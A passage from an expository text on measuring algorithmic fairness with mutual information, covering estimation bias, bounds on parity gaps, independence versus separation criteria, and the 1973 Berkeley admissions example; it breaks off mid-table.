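Dividing by H(S), the entropy of the protected attribute, partly corrects the problem because H(S) is lower when group sizes are unequal. The normalised value is 0.019 for the 5% minority and 0.029 for equal groups. Kamishima's divisor, which also includes the entropy of the decision, gives 0.010 and 0.029 respectively.

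### From a number to a gap

Pinsker's inequality can be used to calculate an upper bound on the gap from I(Ŷ;S) and the minority share. It states that the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual table of groups and decisions and the table under independence. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, each of the four cells differs from its independent value by p(1−p)Δ. Half the sum of these differences is 2p(1−p)Δ, so

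Δ ≤ √(I/2) / (2p(1−p)).

This bound is valid but wasteful for small groups. A tighter one comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to each group separately. The minority's selection rate differs from the overall rate by (1−p)Δ and the majority's by pΔ, so

I ≥ 2p(1−p)²Δ² + 2(1−p)p²Δ² = 2p(1−p)Δ²,

and therefore Δ ≤ √(I/(2p(1−p))). The sharper form of Gupta's theorem gives the same limit for small gaps. For a reported value of 0.001 nats, the two bounds are:

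| Minority share | Bound from the whole table | Bound from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.235 | 0.103 |
| 1% | No limit | 0.225 |

A gap of 23.5 points for a 5% minority would require at least 0.005 nats, so a measured value of 0.001 nats rules it out. But the tighter bound can't be improved much. If the overall selection rate is near 50% and a 5% minority's rate is 10 points below the majority's, the mutual information is about 0.001 nats.

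With more than two groups, the tighter bound also holds between any one group and everyone else, because merging the other groups cannot increase the mutual information. A firm that reports 0.001 nats across many groups has therefore shown that its large groups have similar selection rates, but it has shown much less about its small groups.

Neither bound limits the ratio between selection rates. If a firm selects 1.4% of group A and 0.6% of group B, and the groups are equal in size, the mutual information is only 0.0008 nats, even though members of A are more than twice as likely to be selected.

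### Chance differences in small samples

All these calculations treat the selection rates as exact, but a firm can only estimate them. Suppose a firm gives every applicant the same 50% chance and has 50 applicants from each group. It might select 27 from A and 23 from B. Chance differences in either direction raise the mutual information calculated from the counts, so the average value is above zero even though the true value is zero. In large samples, the average excess is about

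(number of groups − 1)(number of outcomes − 1) / (2n) nats.

Even when selection is independent of group, mutual information estimated from a sample of 100 applicants in two groups averages about 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. True selection rates of 55% and 45% in two equal groups would give the same value. With 1,000 applicants the average falls to 0.0007 bits, but if they belong to 20 groups it rises to about 0.014 bits.

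An analyst can subtract the excess, or estimate it by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the mutual information each time. Either correction removes the excess only on average. About one in twenty of these even-handed firms with 100 applicants would still have a measured value of 0.028 bits or more, nearly as much as the firm with selection rates of 60% and 40%.

No formula can remove the bias exactly. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) considers a family of dependence measures that it calls mutual informations, including ordinary mutual information. It shows that a measure in this family can have an unbiased estimator from k samples only if it is a polynomial of degree at most k in the table's probabilities. Ordinary mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so it has no unbiased estimator from any fixed number of samples.

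The same work proves that no useful measure in the family can be estimated without bias from three or fewer samples. With four or five samples and a two-by-two table, only determinant mutual information can be. It is proportional to the square of the table's determinant, which is p(1−p)Δ for two groups and a yes-or-no decision. Using this measure removes the bias but makes the group-size problem worse. In the hiring example, its value falls from 0.0025 for equal groups to 0.00009 for a 5% minority.

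General confidence intervals for mutual information are very wide. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) first bounds how far the observed table can be from the true one, then how much the entropies can differ as a result. For a two-by-two table with 1,000 people and 95% confidence, its worst-case formula allows an error of 0.68 nats in either direction. The largest possible mutual information is 0.69 nats, so the interval rules out almost no possible values. With a million people, the error is still 0.039 nats, twice the value in the hiring example. A refined version that uses the observed table gives a narrower interval.

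Selection rates are a better starting point when there are two groups and a yes-or-no decision. If the hiring firm treats its 1,000 applicants as a sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap between those rates runs from about 14 to 26 percentage points, which corresponds to a mutual information between 0.014 and 0.049 bits.

### From the training sample to the population

These intervals assume that the people in the sample had no influence on the model. Training with a fairness penalty adjusts a model until its decisions look independent of the protected attribute on the training data, so the value measured on that data may be too low.

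Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, limit this error using a quantity κ. It is an upper limit, in nats, on how much the trained model reveals about the features and groups of the people it was trained on. If n people were in the training data and the groups' true shares p_A and p_B are known, the parity gap in the sample differs from the gap in the population by an average of at most

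(1/p_A + 1/p_B) √((κ + ln 2)/(2n)).

They prove a similar theorem for mutual information. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the average error is at most

η ln 3 + 3h(η), where η = 2√((κ + ln 2)/(2n))

and h(η) is the entropy, in nats, of a yes-or-no event with probability η. In the best case, κ is zero, and the limits are:

| People | Gap, equal groups | Gap, 5% minority | Mutual information |
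|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.4 points | 39 points | 0.52 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 points | 1.2 points | 0.029 nats |

The theorem for mutual information is too loose to certify a low value. Even with a million people, it allows an error larger than the hiring firm's 0.020 nats. The theorem for the gap is much more useful, though the first term in its formula means it requires a larger sample when one group is rare. To keep the error below one point when κ is zero, a firm needs about 55,000 people if the groups are equal and 1.5 million if one group is a 5% minority.

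Real training makes κ larger. If a firm tries 1,000 candidate models and keeps the one with the best results on the training data, κ can be as high as ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For 1,000 people in equal groups, the limit on the gap's error then rises from 7 to 25 points. When a firm updates a model repeatedly, the information drawn from the data at each step adds up, and Zamani and colleagues include validation scores and decisions about when to stop in the total. The simplest remedy is to measure the gap on people whose data played no part in training or choosing the model, which makes κ zero.

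They also warn against confusing κ with the information a model contains about the groups in its training data. A model might reveal almost nothing about who belonged to which group but memorise the other features. Its measured gap could then be far too optimistic.

### When there is nothing to count

Counting does not work for representations or continuous scores, so an analyst needs another way to estimate the mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that uses N samples to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information that holds with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, that lower bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%.

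Rare cases can contribute a lot to the true value, but a sample may miss them. An event with a probability of one in N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original claim about how many samples MINE needs. The claim ignored how strongly rare cases affect an average of exponentials.

This limit does not matter for protected attributes. With 50 samples it is 12.8 nats, while the mutual information between a two-group attribute and a model's outcomes is at most 0.69 nats. An attribute would need more than 370,000 values for the limit to have any effect.

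The limit also applies only to lower bounds, whereas a job board needs an upper bound, which is harder to get. Suppose one board's numbers are unrelated to group, while another board's numbers completely determine the group through a scrambled rule that assigns each possible value to A or B. If no value appears twice in the sample, the two boards' data look alike, and no method can tell them apart without assuming something about how the numbers encode the group.

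Practical estimators make such assumptions, and their results vary widely. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested several on data whose true mutual information was 4 bits. The best version of one estimator gave 3.51 bits from 16,384 samples but 1.14 bits from 256. Two versions of another gave 131 and 412 bits from the larger sample. A neural estimator with too little data may therefore miss dependence, whereas counting exaggerates it in small samples.

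Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three families of estimators and found that none was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods did better than MINE and similar methods when the variables had few dimensions, but were impractical on raw images. Diffusion-based estimators worked best for large values, but needed the most data and tended to overestimate.

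MINE and similar methods stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, which is encouraging for fairness. But "low" is relative to tests that ran from 0 to 10 nats, and the methods' average error across those tests was always above 1 nat. An error of 0.02 nats would be negligible on that scale, though it is as large as the entire value in the hiring example.

Using an estimator as a training target is riskier still, because the encoder can learn to exploit the estimator's errors. *MIST* (2025) describes an estimator learned from examples. It roughly passed a consistency check for independent variables but failed those for data processing and additivity. *MIST* calls the reliability of estimators during optimisation an open challenge.

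### Attackers of different strength

One response is to stop trying to measure all the information in Z and ask how much a particular kind of user could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this precisely. Let V be the set of models that a user can apply, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about the group is the lowest average loss that any of them achieves:

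H_V(S|Z) = min over f in V of E[−ln f(S|Z)].

The usable information is the improvement over the best guess without Z:

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message shows the difference. It contains all the information in the original text, but a reader without the key can use none of it.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes much more of it usable. Similarly, a linear classifier cannot use the scores of 30, 50 and 70 to predict group until it is also given their squares. So if a representation has been tested against only one kind of classifier, there is no guarantee that later processing cannot bring back group information.

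Xu and colleagues showed that adversarial training has this weakness. They used three datasets (*Adult*, German credit and Heritage Health) and three kinds of attacker: a classifier that compares each person with similar people in the training data, a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. They trained features to defeat one kind of attacker, then tested how well the others could recover the protected attribute. Each attacker usually recovered the least from the features trained to defeat it.

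In one case, features trained against the classifier that compares similar people looked evenly mixed by group in a plot, but a two-layer network recovered the attribute from them with an AUC of 0.857. For two groups, an AUC that high means some threshold on the network's output selects one group at a rate at least 46 percentage points above the other's. A firm that used these features could therefore have a parity gap of 46 points, even though the features had passed a fairness test.

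Gupta and colleagues found that even a model no more complex than the original adversary could easily predict the group from some adversarially trained representations after each number was rescaled to a standard range, a routine step before training a classifier. Some of these representations led to wider parity gaps than an ordinary model trained with no fairness constraint. Gupta and colleagues conclude that testing a representation by trying to predict S from it can make unfair representations look fair.

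Usable information has a statistical advantage in that its value in a sample approaches the true value at a known rate, as Xu and colleagues prove, provided the set V is not too rich. But the guarantee is loose at the scale that matters here. If the attackers never assign a probability below 1%, the part of the error due to chance is up to 0.25 nats with 10,000 people and 95% confidence. The error bound also includes a term that grows with the richness of V, so protection against stronger attackers is harder to verify.

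The strength of attackers matters much less for a final yes-or-no decision, because a table of groups and decisions captures the whole relationship between the two. A low measured value for Ŷ on a large new sample is therefore much stronger evidence that the true value is low than a low measured value for Z.

### Other measures of dependence

Some of these problems come from mutual information itself, so another measure might avoid them. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of the decision or score can have with any function of the group. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the two are independent. For the scores of 30, 50 and 70, the ordinary correlation with group is 0, but the maximal correlation is 0.6.

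The chi-squared measure compares the same two tables as mutual information, but adds up squared differences:

χ² = Σ (P(ŷ,s) − P(ŷ)P(s))² / (P(ŷ)P(s)).

With two groups, the χ² measure is the square of the maximal correlation. It involves no logarithms, and standard statistical tests already use it. Zamani and colleagues use the fact that a χ² distance is never smaller than the corresponding KL divergence in nats, so a low χ² value also guarantees low mutual information.

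The Wasserstein dependence measure, from *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), replaces the KL divergence used in mutual information with the average distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, use it to train fairer text classifiers. They prefer it to mutual information because small changes in the data can greatly alter mutual information, and because proving that mutual information is high can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with its value.

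The sample-size argument does not matter when one of the variables is a group, because the required number of samples is roughly e raised to the mutual information, and with two groups that is at most 2. The argument matters more for the method of Leteno and colleagues, who penalise the dependence between the internal representations of two models, which can be very large. They train the second model to predict the protected attribute so that they can avoid using recorded groups.

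The stronger point is that a small difference in outcomes can produce high mutual information. Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of customers and charges everyone in group A £50.00 and everyone in group B £50.10. The price completely reveals the group, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as if the prices were £30 and £70. The Wasserstein measure is about 0.05 for the 10p difference and 20 for the £40 difference, which better reflects what customers lose.

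But if someone later applies a threshold between £50.00 and £50.10, everyone in one group will get a yes and everyone in the other will get a no. This risk shows up in the mutual information but not in the Wasserstein measure. The Wasserstein measure also depends on units, while rescaling the numbers does not change mutual information. An encoder could make the Wasserstein measure tiny by dividing every number in Z by 1,000, and a firm could undo this by rescaling, the same step that exposed the hidden groups in Gupta's tests.

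The measures compare as follows for selection rates of 60% and 40%. The Wasserstein figures assign the same distance to a change of group as to a change of decision.

| Measure | Equal groups | 5% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.029 | 0.0055 |
| Mutual information divided by H(S) | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| Chi-squared | 0.040 | 0.0079 |
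| Squared determinant | 0.0025 | 0.00009 |
| Wasserstein dependence | 0.10 | 0.019 |

Every measure except the parity gap shrinks when the disadvantaged group is small, though maximal correlation and Wasserstein dependence are still proportional to the gap. A firm concerned about a small minority should report that group's selection rate with an uncertainty interval, whichever measure it used in training.

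### Independent of which groups, and among whom

Even a mutual information of exactly zero depends on the choice of groups and people. *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2025) uses the example of a die. With a fair die, the events "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" are dependent, because they occur together one time in six, while independence would require one time in nine. If the die is loaded so that it shows only 2 or 3, each half the time, the same two events are independent.

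The same is true of a hiring rule. The model that selected everyone in the north of the city had a mutual information of 0.029 bits, but it would have zero in a city where half of each group lives in the north. A measured zero therefore applies to a model and a particular set of applicants, and may not hold when the firm recruits elsewhere.

Derr and Williamson make this dependence on data explicit by using Richard von Mises's theory of probability, which defines a probability as the long-run frequency of an outcome in a sequence. They picture an endless sequence of people with a decision for each. The decisions are fair to a group if the frequency of "yes" among its members is the same as in the whole sequence. Von Mises used the same condition to define a sequence as random if no rule from a chosen list can pick out a part with a different frequency. Fairness to a list of groups is therefore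 mathematically the same as randomness with respect to that list.

No useful set of decisions can therefore be fair to every possible group. The people the firm selected are a group too, with a selection rate of 100%. Only a trivial set of decisions, such as giving everyone the same answer, avoids this problem. So someone must decide which groups count, and Derr and Williamson argue that this is an ethical choice that mathematics cannot settle. Combinations, such as sex and race together, need to be listed separately.

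They deal only with exact independence in infinite sequences and leave approximate independence to future work. A firm has a finite number of applicants and a measured mutual information above zero, so it must also decide how large a gap it will accept for each group on the list.

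## The view that only equally qualified people should be compared

The hiring firm could defend its selection rates of 60% and 40% by pointing to the work trial, which 80% of group A passed but only 40% of group B. The firm selected 70% of the people who passed and 20% of those who failed, whichever group they came from. Many researchers would accept that defence because they consider dependence on a protected attribute unfair only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. They would therefore minimise I(Ŷ;S|Y), or I(Ŷ;S|C) for a set of legitimate qualifications C. The firm's I(Ŷ;S|Y) is zero, and its 0.029 bits of unconditional mutual information come entirely from the difference between the groups' trial results.

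### Objections to equal selection rates

If the firm could predict the work trial perfectly, it would select 400 people from group A and 200 from group B. The mutual information between decision and group would be 0.125 bits, so the rule would violate independence even though it makes no mistakes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a predictor that matches the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. Requiring zero conditional mutual information would allow the rule. Once Y is known, a perfect prediction of Y gives no further information about S, so I(Ŷ;S|Y) is zero whatever the base rates.

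Their other objection is that independence permits a firm to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. For example, a firm could select 50 people from each of two groups of 100, where half of each group is qualified. It could select all 50 qualified people from group A and 50 people at random from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified, rejected | 0 | 25 |
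| Unqualified, selected | 0 | 25 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 50 | 25 |

Both selection rates are 50%, so I(Ŷ;S) is zero. But among the 100 qualified people, the firm selects all of group A and half of group B. The overall selection rate among them is 75%, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The entropy is 0 bits in group A and 1 bit in group B, an average of 0.5, so the mutual information among qualified people is 0.311 bits. Among unqualified people, the firm selects none of group A and half of group B, which also gives 0.311 bits, so I(Ŷ;S|Y) is 0.311 bits.

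Everyone the firm hired from group A can do the job, but only half of those it hired from group B can. A manager who looks at their performance may conclude that group B is a bad risk. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that a firm could hire this way on purpose to give the group a bad track record. It can also happen without bad intent. Hardt and colleagues note that a model with little training data from one group will tend to choose badly from that group. Dwork and colleagues cite a report of firms that interviewed enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but took less care to invite the best ones.

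Dwork and colleagues give two more cases in which selection rates are equal but the result is unfair. In the first, a minority's most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An employer who knows only the majority's habits recruits from finance in both groups and misses the minority's best candidates. In the second, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of both groups, but picks minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are not, so almost everyone who responds belongs to the minority.

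### Equal error rates and similar individuals

Hardt and colleagues proposed replacing independence with equalised odds, the condition I(Ŷ;S|Y) = 0. They also proposed a weaker alternative, equal opportunity. A bank that satisfies equal opportunity gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the chance for people who would default may differ between groups.

A firm can reach equalised odds without retraining its model, by changing some decisions at random. Suppose a model selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in group A, but 60% and 30% in group B, where it predicts less well. The firm can match group B's rates by randomly rejecting 30% of the people the model selected in A and accepting 20% of those it turned down. The rates in A are then 0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% for qualified people and 0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 30% for unqualified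 people.

This makes decisions worse for group A without improving them for group B. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in that poor prediction for a minority now reduces the accuracy of all the firm's decisions, which gives the firm a reason to collect better data about that minority. But a firm that cannot get better data, or does not find it worth the expense, will go on making worse decisions in group A.

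Dwork and colleagues prefer to compare individuals. Their rule needs a metric, d, that measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, two people's chances of selection may differ by at most d. They prove that the largest gap in selection rates this rule allows between two groups is the Wasserstein distance between the groups, measured with d.

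The hiring example reaches that limit. Let the distance d be 0 between two people with the same trial result and 0.5 between two people with different results. Making group A's results match group B's requires moving 40% of group A a distance of 0.5, so the gap in selection rates can be as large as 20 percentage points, which is the firm's actual gap. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees equal selection rates only when the groups are already alike.

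### Berkeley admissions in 1973

A fairness criterion can condition on variables other than the recorded outcome. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) uses the name conditional parity for the general requirement that I(Ŷ;S|C) = 0. Equalised odds is the special case where C is Y, and plain independence is the case where C is empty.

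Their best-known example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives totals of 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, of whom the university admitted 44% and 35%. It also breaks the figures down for six majors:

| Major | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
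| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

(DePaul prints 835 men for major A, but the total in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* implies 825.)

In these six majors combined, about 45% of men and 30% of women got in, and the mutual information between admission and sex is 0.015 bits. Within majors, the difference mostly disappears. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and the conditional mutual information is about 0.003 bits, while chance alone would produce about 0.001. If each major is given the same weight for both sexes, as in the Pennsylvania handout, the average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women.

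The two results differ because men and women applied to different subjects. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to majors A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants. Nearly nine tenths of the remaining 0.003 bits comes from major A, where women's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher than men's. Mutual information has no sign, so an investigator could not tell from the figure alone which sex had the advantage.

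The right measure, 0.015 or 0.003 bits, depends on whose conduct we are judging. An admissions committee can choose only among the people who apply to it, so conditioning on the major is a fair way to judge committees. It is less clearly a fair way to judge the university, which influences how many places each subject has. If a university gave fewer places per applicant to the subjects that women preferred, every committee could still be even-handed, and I(Ŷ;S|C) would be zero. The table also cannot show why women applied where they did. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests using only the joint statistics of Ŷ, S and Y have a general limit of this kind, because situations that seem to differ in fairness can produce identical statistics.

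Someone therefore has to decide which conditions are legitimate. Ritov and colleagues acknowledge that naming a condition permits the decision-maker to discriminate on it. Their example is car insurers, which have charged drivers more in mostly minority neighbourhoods and justified this by a higher risk of accidents. If postcode is a proxy for race, a test that compares only drivers with the same postcode can detect almost none of the difference in price between racial groups.

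Dwork and colleagues face the same problem with their metric. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation should propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their framework. Publishing the choice at least lets people dispute it, which they cannot do if a firm picks the conditions that make its record look best and doesn't disclose them.

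Conditional parity detects opposing biases that cancel out overall, which independence misses. For example, a university could have equal overall admission rates because some departments favour men and others favour women to the same extent. Ritov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is rare. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reports that conditional parity has been studied less than the other criteria for decisions with more than two outcomes, and proposes a version for several outcomes and several groups.

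### Replies in defence of independence

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines Dwork and Hardt's arguments and finds the case against independence "rather weak". The outline of Räz's conference talk in Class Central's *Group Fairness* includes gerrymandering, the insufficiency of separation and the effect of small gains in accuracy, all of which bear on the objections above.

Gerrymandering here means choosing unfairly within a group while keeping selection rates equal across groups, as the firm did when it drew lots in group B. Separation also permits this. The firm could select 70% of those who passed the trial in each group by taking the 280 best performers among the 400 in A and the 140 weakest among the 200 in B. If it also selects 20% of those who failed in each group, I(Ŷ;S|Y) is zero, and the people it hired from group B will again perform worse. Using trial marks instead of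 pass or fail would expose this, but the firm could then exploit differences the marks don't capture.

The careless-selection example shows that independence is not sufficient for fairness, which is all Dwork and colleagues claim it shows. It does not show that independence is unnecessary. A firm could be required to select equal shares of both groups and also to choose the strongest applicants within each, which would rule out careless selection. This reply is sound, but separation still has an advantage because it rules out the lottery in group B without needing a second rule.

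The perfect-predictor objection needs a different answer. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) reports that Räz calls independence a "non-conservative" measure, because a perfect predictor generally fails it and satisfying it forces a change in the status quo. Separation and sufficiency are both compatible with perfect prediction at any base rates, so an institution that checked only those two could reproduce every difference in its records and pass. It would violate only independence, which clarifies Räz's conclusion that independence plays a distinctive role.

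This is a good reason to want some criterion that doesn't rely only on the recorded outcome, especially since Y may be biased. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that courts often measure crime by re-arrest, which depends on the police, and that credit records can omit the informal loans that some immigrant communities have relied on. They add that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect how society defines crime. But the argument does not show that selection rates should be made equal, because part of a recorded difference may be real and fair.

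An example from Ritov and colleagues shows why the choice of Y matters. The American Civil Liberties Union found that African American adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as Anglo American adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues argue that this does not prove the police targeted anyone, because the groups may use cannabis at different rates, and the right comparison is between users. That is correct if Y is actual use, but if Y came from past charges, the comparison would judge the police by their own decisions.

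Ritov and colleagues do accept independence where no qualification is relevant. Their example is public secondary schools, which often fill places by lottery because every family has the same claim to a place. This suggests the disagreement is mostly about what belongs in C. People who think nothing belongs there, because everyone has an equal claim or because all the recorded differences are unjust, will favor independence.

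### Accuracy short of perfection

Hardt and colleagues also claim that separation becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate. This is true at perfect accuracy, which no real predictor reaches. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* proves that a score violates both separation and independence more strongly as ordinary training brings it closer to the best possible score.

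In an extreme version of the hiring example, the firm knows nothing about its applicants except their group. It could assign everyone a score of 60%, the average chance of passing the trial across the two groups. This score satisfies separation and has an average log loss of 0.97 bits. Assigning 80% to everyone in A and 40% to everyone in B is more accurate and lowers the loss to 0.85 bits, but the score then identifies each person's group, and I(R;S|Y) rises from 0 to 0.875 bits. With perfect information about applicants, I(R;S|Y) would return to 0.

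As a model becomes more accurate, it can therefore move further from separation for most of the way to perfect prediction. This weakens the perfect-predictor objection as a practical argument, because a firm with ordinary data may have to give up accuracy to meet either criterion.

### Why independence and separation conflict

A firm might hope to satisfy both criteria at once. For yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, it can do so only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is useless. Let p_A and p_B be the base rates, t the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model selects, and f the share of people with a negative outcome whom it selects. Separation makes t and f the same in both groups, so each group's selection rate is

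q_s = p_s t + (1 − p_s) f.

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B)(t − f).

Independence requires the left side to be zero, so either p_A = p_B or t = f. If t = f, people with positive outcomes have no better chance than anyone else. In the hiring example, the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the 20-point gap.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the proof with an invented bank that pre-selects mortgage applications for closer examination. Among the applicants, 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with 200 of the 2,000 young workers. The table shows three ways to pre-select, and each pair of figures lists experienced workers first.

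| Method | All applicants selected | Repayers selected | Non-repayers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to a lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal error rates | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal selection rates | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Only the lottery satisfies both criteria. With equal selection rates, 78% of the experienced workers who pass the first stage would repay, compared with only 23% of the young workers who pass, so the bank's staff would soon notice the difference.

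Dutch investigators have compared a group's share of the people an algorithm flags with its share of the population, for example in a study of checks on student grants. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, prove that this comparison is equivalent to testing for independence. They recommend that investigators examine base rates before relying on it, but accept that outcome data are often missing and that labels from past human decisions, such as hiring, should be used with caution.

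The proof depends on Y having only two values. Suppose the work trial has three grades, and in either group the firm selects 20% of people with the lowest grade, 50% with the middle grade and 80% with the highest. The grades are split 10%, 80% and 10% in group A, and 40%, 20% and 40% in group B. The firm then selects half of each group, so both criteria hold even though the predictor is useful and the groups differ. Such a balance is unlikely to arise by chance, but it shows that the criteria do not always conflict when Y has more than two values.

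Dwork and colleagues find the same conflict in their own framework. In their example, a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people, and 90 of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. A lender shows a better loan offer to a share h of people with high scores and a share l of those with low scores. The two groups see the offer at equal rates only if 0.1h + 0.9l = 0.9h + 0.1l, which means h = l, so the lender has to ignore credit scores.

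Their solution keeps selection rates equal but no longer requires similar people in different groups to be treated similarly. It matches each member of the minority with comparable members of the majority, the strongest with the strongest, and treats them the same as their matches. Similar people within each group are still treated similarly, which prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy. Dwork and colleagues think this makes sense when a metric fails to reflect potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. Although their paper is a standard source for the case against independence, it contains one of the better methods for achieving it.

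### The price of separation

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* studies how much utility a model loses by satisfying separation. It plots utility, I(Ŷ;Y), against violation of separation, I(Ŷ;S|Y). The frontier is the highest utility achievable at each level of violation.

Its main theorem concerns firms that may choose between models at random and disclose which one made each decision. If one model has a utility of 0.20 bits and no violation, and another has 0.30 bits and a violation of 0.04, choosing between them with a fair coin gives a utility of 0.25 bits and a violation of 0.02. Any point on the line between two attainable models is therefore attainable, so the frontier bends downwards or runs straight, and each further equal reduction in violation means giving up at least as much utility as the one before. The theorem also shows that mixing two models is always enough to get as close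 to the frontier as desired.

Another theorem shows that a conflict is unavoidable if the features X are independent of S among people with the same outcome and every outcome occurs in every group. The most useful model with zero violation is then no better than the best model that ignores S, so any model that gains extra utility from S must violate separation. The first assumption is demanding, and the paper acknowledges that raw data may not meet it. A proxy such as an address usually remains related to group among people who all passed the trial, and then even a model that never sees S can violate separation.

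A third result limits how much dependence an auditor could find between the decision and the group among people with the same outcome Y. Suppose the auditor assigns one score based on the decision and another based on the group, and each score lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero at each outcome. For any such pair of scores, the average absolute covariance given Y is at most √(2v), where v is the violation in nats. A violation of 0.02 nats gives a limit of 0.2.

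To approach the frontier in practice, the paper adds an estimate of I(Ŷ;S|Y) to the training loss. The estimate averages the predicted probabilities for each combination of group and recorded outcome, much as the prejudice remover does for each group. The paper also rescales the two parts of the loss so that neither dominates training. The experiments used five-fold cross-validation and compared this penalty with adversarial and other methods.

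The loss of utility from enforcing separation varied by dataset. On Bank, which has 45,000 records, models kept most of their utility until the violation was very small, and then utility fell steeply. The decline was gentler on Adult and COMPAS. The new penalty usually gave the steadiest results, but FairDRO had a slightly better frontier on Adult when the comparison used predicted probabilities, and INFOFAIR did slightly better on COMPAS when it used final decisions.

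On *Adult*, a model without sex as an input had almost no violation, and adding sex raised both utility and violation, as the theorem about unavoidable conflict predicts. The low violation without sex is surprising because the dataset's "relationship" feature nearly reveals a person's sex. However, the inputs had only 16 columns after encoding, too few to give every category of every feature its own column, so some of the strongest proxies may have been missing.

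On the CelebA photographs, several rival methods seemed fair once a threshold had turned their probabilities into decisions, but the probabilities still depended on the protected attribute among images with the same label. A firm that later changed the threshold could bring the disparity back. The new penalty directly reduced the dependence in the probabilities.

The hardest test was to predict which of 20 occupations a person had, with nine racial groups. The penalty again steadily reduced the violation towards zero while keeping accuracy competitive. However, the main version of this dataset had only 2,576 people for 180 combinations of occupation and race. For estimates based on counts, the average excess due to chance is given by the formula for ordinary mutual information multiplied by the number of possible recorded outcomes. Even perfectly fair decisions would therefore show a violation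 of about 20 × 19 × 8 / 5,152 = 0.59 nats. This is only a rough guide, because there are about 14 people per combination and averaged probabilities fluctuate less than counts. A second version of the dataset, with 576,000 people, reduces the figure to 0.003 nats and is a much better basis for judging whether a model treats people in the same occupation alike.

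## The view that discrimination depends on what causes the outcome

Comparing equally qualified applicants still means comparing different people. Many researchers think a complaint of discrimination is instead about one person, and whether the decision would have been different if that person had belonged to the other group. On this view, discrimination depends on how the protected attribute S influences the decision Ŷ. We can't determine that influence from the joint distribution of Ŷ and S, because the distribution can be the same whether S completely determines a firm's decisions or has no effect on them.

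### Equal rates that hide discrimination

Suppose that half of each group of applicants lives in the north of the city and half in the south. A person's group, S, and district, T, are then like two independent coin flips. The firm accepts members of group A only if they live in the north and members of group B only if they live in the south.

| Group | District | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
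| A | North | 250 | 250 |
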